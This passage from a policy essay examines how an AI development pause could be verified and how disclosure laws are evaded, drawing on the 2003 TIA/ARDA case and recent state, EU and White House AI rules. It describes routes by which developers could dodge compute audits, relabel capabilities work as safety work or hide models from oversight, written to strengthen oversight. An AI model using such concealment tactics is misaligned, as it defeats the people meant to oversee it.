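Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Under the draft treaty, governments would use sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblower tips to locate existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

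If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a 16-chip limit is fairly safe at first. But after a year in which efficiency improves sixfold, the same chips could get the same result in ten months, and a cheating developer might own several groups of 16.

Inspectors would then have to determine what the chips are being used for. The draft treaty calls for tamper-resistant devices on the chips to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. Until those devices exist, inspectors would need continuous physical access. Distinguishing training from running would still not be enough for proposals that allow some research, because safety and capabilities experiments can use the same chips and software.

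Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and with what data. A company would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The published report would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects the company had classed as harmless.

The paper suggests that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company that normally spends 64 percent on capabilities could hide roughly a tenth of its usual capabilities work during a full pause, close to the lower case in the 12-month example. But the paper also warns that executives could lie, staff could run work on outside computers, and a company could classify capabilities research as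 something else.

A waiting period needs a different check, since the question is when staff first used a particular model. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that companies file a hash of each new model with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The company could test the model for safety but do nothing else with it until the wait was over. The hash would prove that the model existed on a certain date, but this check could not reveal a model whose hash the company never filed.

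Evaluators who work inside the company could look for such a model, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them. But access to the building may not be enough, as the NSA's own inspectors could not search its networks for undisclosed copies of the email records the agency said it had deleted. Evaluators at an AI company would need to search its computers themselves and arrive without notice.

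Company-based checks don't cover a government's own secret projects. A pause law could exempt military AI in a classified annex, as Congress did for intelligence tools in 2003. Other countries would have little reason to keep to a pause if they suspected such an exception. The Soviet Union won support for its biological weapons program partly by telling its scientists that the Americans were cheating.

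### Would safety research survive?

Safety researchers could do useful work during a pause because they could still study existing models. Most of the plans also try to protect this work. A waiting period leaves time for safety tests, and in Dean and Larsen's example the share of computing used for research unrelated to capabilities rises from 4 percent to 11 percent.

Much safety research also makes models more useful. A method that stops a model from misunderstanding instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count work with both effects as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather restrict some harmless work than let harmful work through. They would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if officials found it too hard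 to apply. A strict pause could therefore stop some of the safety research it was meant to make time for.

If a pause exempts safety research too broadly, developers could use the exemption to continue capabilities research. Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons allowed defensive research, as did the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and the convention's exemption helped the Soviet Union hide its weapons work. Auditors could reduce this risk by examining randomly chosen safety projects in detail, but they would need enough expertise to recognize capabilities research labeled as safety work.

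Safety research would also need its own money. If a pause reduced a company's income, managers might cut the safety staff along with everyone else. When Total Information Awareness was cancelled, ARDA took over search tools but refused to pay for the privacy safeguards. Lawmakers who want safety research to continue through a pause should fund it explicitly and make somebody responsible for spending the money.

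## What the cases imply for oversight that relies on disclosure

Governments have so far regulated AI development mostly by requiring organizations to report on it rather than pause it. This oversight works only if organizations report their most controversial projects, and the events of 2003 gave them a reason to withhold those reports.

DARPA published the names, aims and budgets of the projects in Total Information Awareness, and Congress closed the office that ran them. ARDA, an intelligence office doing similar research, kept its $64 million program. ARDA had a website, but its budget was secret. Sniffen reported that the office was not listed in the government's 684-page official directory.

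The two programs differed in more than publicity. Poindexter ran DARPA's program, which might have searched private records, while ARDA said it had given its researchers no government or private data. ARDA also awarded its contracts two months before the outcry over DARPA's program began, so it had not gone quiet to escape Congress. The contrast shows how much a research office could gain from secrecy, but it does not show that any office chose secrecy because of the ban.

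DARPA published its plans for Total Information Awareness but got little lasting credit for its openness. EPIC (2025), a white paper on data mining from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, calls the program "covert" and describes Congress as uninformed.

### When hiding pays

An organization gains by hiding a program when

(*d* − *h*) × *V* > *C* + *q* × *F*

Here *d* is the chance of cancellation if the organization discloses the program, *h* is the chance of cancellation if it hides the program, and *V* is the program's value to the organization. The cost of hiding, *C*, includes secure offices and the loss of researchers or customers that publicity would have attracted. The chance of exposure is *q*, and the penalty for exposure is *F*.

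Suppose an agency values a program at $100 million. If it discloses the program, there is a 30 percent chance of cancellation. If it hides the program, there is a 10 percent chance that someone exposes it, and exposure always leads to cancellation. Hiding the program therefore lowers the risk of cancellation by 20 percentage points, which is worth $20 million. Hiding it costs $5 million, and a $20 million penalty for exposure adds an expected $2 million, so the agency comes out $13 million ahead by hiding.

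| Change to the invented example | Benefit of hiding | Cost plus expected penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $7 million | Hide |
| No penalty | $20 million | $5 million | Hide |
| Penalty of $200 million | $20 million | $25 million | Disclose |
| Audits and whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure to 25 percent | $5 million | $10 million | Disclose |
| A safe harbor cuts the chance of cancellation after disclosure to 15 percent | $5 million | $7 million | Disclose |

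Penalties are a weak deterrent when exposure is unlikely. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million to deter hiding, which is more than the program is worth. Audits and whistleblower protection work better in this example because they raise the chance of exposure, which brings both the penalty and cancellation. With the original $20 million penalty, hiding stops being profitable once that chance passes about 21 percent.

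A safe harbor protects people who report on themselves. In American aviation, for example, a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. A similar rule for AI might guarantee that a project disclosed on time by its owner gets a full review before anyone can cancel it. Lawmakers would need an exception for urgent dangers, or companies could use disclosure to protect work that ought to stop.

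### Does disclosure cause concealment?

Some of the best evidence comes from environmental regulation, and it is mixed. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts after a federal law required suppliers to report violations to their customers. The larger suppliers, which had to mail these reports, cut their violations by 30 to 44 percent. Disclosure seems to have improved their conduct, but suppliers do much of their own testing, so some of the improvement could be in what they recorded rather than what they did.

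Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) studied factories in the same state, which had to report toxic releases only if they used more than a set amount of a chemical. As much as 40 percent of the apparent fall in pollution may have come from factories dropping below that threshold and no longer reporting. AI developers could likewise drop below a computing threshold and stop reporting.

Police in New Orleans came to rely on a private camera network that the city's reporting rule did not cover, but the network was faster than the official search, so they might have used it even without the rule. Anthropic's behavior suggests that disclosure does not always lead organizations to hide what they do. It has published risk reports and let METR describe its internal models, although both could encourage stricter regulation. A company may gain trust or influence over future rules by disclosing,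 and those benefits can outweigh the risk.

### The Data Mining Reporting Act

After the 2003 ban, Senator Wyden tried to close the gap between DARPA and ARDA. By February 2004 he was pressing the executive branch to tell Congress about all its data-mining projects. Senator Russ Feingold (2007), in *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, thanked Wyden for his continuing support as he reintroduced a bill to require such reports. The bill became law that August as the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act.

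The act, *Title 42, § 2000ee–3* of the U.S. Code, requires every agency that uses or develops data mining to report on it to Congress each year and to publish the report. The agency must describe its data sources, explain what makes a pattern suspicious, and assess how well the system works and how it affects privacy. Because the act covers development and work by contractors, it would probably have applied to both DARPA's program and ARDA's. If a project moves to another agency, that agency must report it.

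But the definition of data mining leaves large gaps. It excludes searches that start from a known suspect and programs whose only purpose is to detect fraud, waste or abuse in government programs. DOGE gave that kind of reason for combining federal records in 2025. An agency that searched records only for that purpose would not have to report the searches, however many people's records they covered.

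Classified details go into an annex that is available to ten congressional committees but not to the public. The act sets no penalty for an agency that reports late, badly or not at all.

EPIC reviewed 29 reports and found that agencies largely decided for themselves what to include. ODNI concluded only twice that the act required it to report an active program, and described the others as voluntary. In 2016 and 2017, for example, it said that a program that looked for changes in communications before events such as terrorist attacks was exempt because it did not generate individuals' identities. The act contains no such exemption. ODNI gave the same reason for exempting a video analysis program in 2017 and 2018, then formally reported it in 2019 with much the same description. Still, the voluntary entries disclosed that these programs existed.

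The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote much fuller reports than ODNI, often more than 60 pages long compared with about ten. But even before the act passed, the DHS Privacy Office's *2007 Data Mining Report* (2007) left out programs that the previous year's report had included, because they did not meet the definition it had to use. After 2019 the department stopped publishing on time. It released a report for 2020 and 2021 only after EPIC filed a records request in June 2023, and had published nothing on later years by November 2025.

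The FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) have never published a data-mining report. The FBI told EPIC it had found none, while the DEA would neither confirm nor deny that any existed. EPIC thinks the FBI's work with Palantir looks like data mining, but much of it could be searches that begin with a suspect, which are exempt. An outsider cannot tell whether an agency that hasn't published a report has nothing to report, has sent Congress a secret annex, or is ignoring the law.

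Congress got a much better response after it threatened in February 2003 to cut off funding for Total Information Awareness. DARPA delivered a detailed report on time, though heavy press attention may also have contributed. EPIC wants Congress to add an enforcement mechanism to the 2007 act, such as restricting funds when an agency's reports are inadequate. It also wants agencies to announce when they send Congress a secret annex, as the CIA and DHS already do.

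### What the newer AI rules reach

Federal agencies also publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, a practice that began with a 2020 executive order. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their individual uses, and other agencies leave out national security systems. A civilian agency's AI tool could therefore drop out of the public inventories by moving to an intelligence agency, much as parts of Total Information Awareness moved to ARDA.

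The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first state law designed to address potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The law requires each large developer of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how it manages such risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, but the company may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that the framework must explain how the company secures the files of unreleased models.

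More specific information about internal models goes only to the state. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are usually due every three months, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Companies submit them confidentially, and the state's public records law does not apply to them, according to a digest from Plural Policy. The office's yearly public report, which starts in 2027, will cover safety incidents instead, with the details anonymized and combined.

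California's definition of a frontier model may already be out of date. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach that level. Anthropic still has to publish a framework if it has trained any model above the threshold and earns enough revenue. But some of its most capable models may be exempt from the duties that apply to each frontier model.

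New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered, which would do little to deter a company that values an internal model at billions of dollars. California's whistleblower protections may be a stronger deterrent, because employees who feel safe reporting a violation make exposure more likely.

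Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Perez points out that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a running system. Of the 40 AI governance instruments Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe and Asia, only seven contained binding requirements on stopping.

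The EU relies more on disclosure to regulators than SB 53 does, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI send safety reports to its AI Office, and publish summaries only if doing so would help reduce risk. The detailed report on a model is due when the company puts it on the market, so a company could use a stronger model internally for months before the report is due. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes.

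The newest audit commitments come from the White House accord of September 29, 2026. Its six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary and also cover internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord leaves room for federal legislation later (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*).

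*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. It is too early to judge how much access the auditors will get or whether the public will see their findings.

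| Rule | Internal or unfinished systems | Classified work | Projects that move | Who reads the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Mining Reporting Act | Yes, if the search is for suspicious patterns | In a secret annex | The new agency must report | Congress; the public, except for the annex |
| Federal AI inventories | Mostly systems in use or planned | No | Lost if they move to an intelligence agency | Public |
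| California's SB 53 | Yes, for models above the computing threshold | Companies may redact it | Lost if they move to a federal agency | Public for frameworks; state officials for internal-use summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably, through the framework | No separate route for it | Lost if they move to a federal agency | Public and state officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably, through the framework and later audits | No separate route for it | Lost if they move to a federal agency | Public, state officials and auditors |
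| EU code of practice | Partly; the model report is due at market release | Exempt if solely for defense or national security | Lost if they become solely military | EU AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| White House accord | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | No known rule | Company boards and auditors; others not yet clear |

None of the AI rules requires an organization that ends a project to report where the project's staff, tools and data went. State governments also have no authority over federal agencies, so their reporting systems would no longer cover a model that a company handed to a federal agency.

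### The testing framework the White House has not released

The federal government has kept its own rules for reviewing frontier models secret. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the order asked for a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The administration finalized the framework in August but still had not released it in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

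In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one detail of the plan, its exemption for cheaper models that anyone can download. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) was still asking in October which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

More than two dozen groups from the left and right called for the release of the White House AI framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued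 on its behalf that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products. The framework is voluntary, so this overstates the government's formal power, but a company that had watched the government force Anthropic's models offline in June might not feel free to refuse.

The government responded to the suit in mid-September with 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called the disclosure "very partly" successful. The government then declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

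Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld on October 30. The 30 records total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework. Another 28 are messages to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" that could use a model before its release. The government said releasing information it had classified could cause "grave damage to national security".

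Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The partner names come from companies' confidential customer lists, and a detailed description of the tests could help a developer train a model to pass them. It is much harder to see why the public cannot read any part of the seven-page framework. A company can announce that its model has been through government review, but customers cannot judge what that means without knowing what the review requires.

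### Public reports or confidential review

Public reports let people with no official role find problems, sometimes in records that nobody expected to matter. Shane Harris used a public list of research agreements to help show that the Total Information Awareness prototype had survived under the name Basketball. A confidential reviewer might never have thought to check that list, or might have known about the prototype's survival and been unable to reveal it.

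Public reporting gives organizations the strongest reason to hide information or write vaguely. ODNI's report for 2018 repeated the previous year's description of one program, including a typographical error. Full publication could also help attackers, especially if a report explains how to defeat a model's safeguards.

Organizations can be more candid in private because admitting a problem there does them less harm. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged in its private risk report that AI might be speeding up its research more than the public version said.

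Confidential review by legislators has a poor record as a check. Members often vote on classified annexes without reading them, and those who do read them often cannot discuss them with their staff, let alone voters. The legislators who wrote the 2003 exception knew that some of the research would continue, but secrecy kept their decision from the people who had demanded the ban.

Reviewers with security clearances have had more influence when they could publish their conclusions. The surveillance court, ruling in secret, found serious violations in the NSA's email program, then let it resume and expand. By contrast, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its criticism of the bulk phone program, and Congress banned bulk collection the next year. Snowden's leak had already made that program a public issue, so the board's report was only one cause of the ban.

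Auditors can examine more than legislators have time to, but their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution.

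Under the White House accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, much like the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A government office could assign the auditors instead, and the companies could pay them through a shared fund. The auditors would need to choose which computers and projects to inspect, and to publish a conclusion without dangerous details. For classified work, they would also need security clearances and a right to report to more than one congressional committee.

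Audits would catch more transfers if the sponsor of every cancelled program had to file a closing report listing who received its tools, data and remaining money, and where its main teams went. The classified parts could go to an auditor, with a public notice that they existed. In 2003 such a report would have had to name ARDA as the new home of DARPA's experimental network, at least in its classified parts. Congress had agreed to let some of the work continue, so the report would not have stopped the transfer, but an auditor could have checked whether Basketball was among the tools Congress meant to allow.
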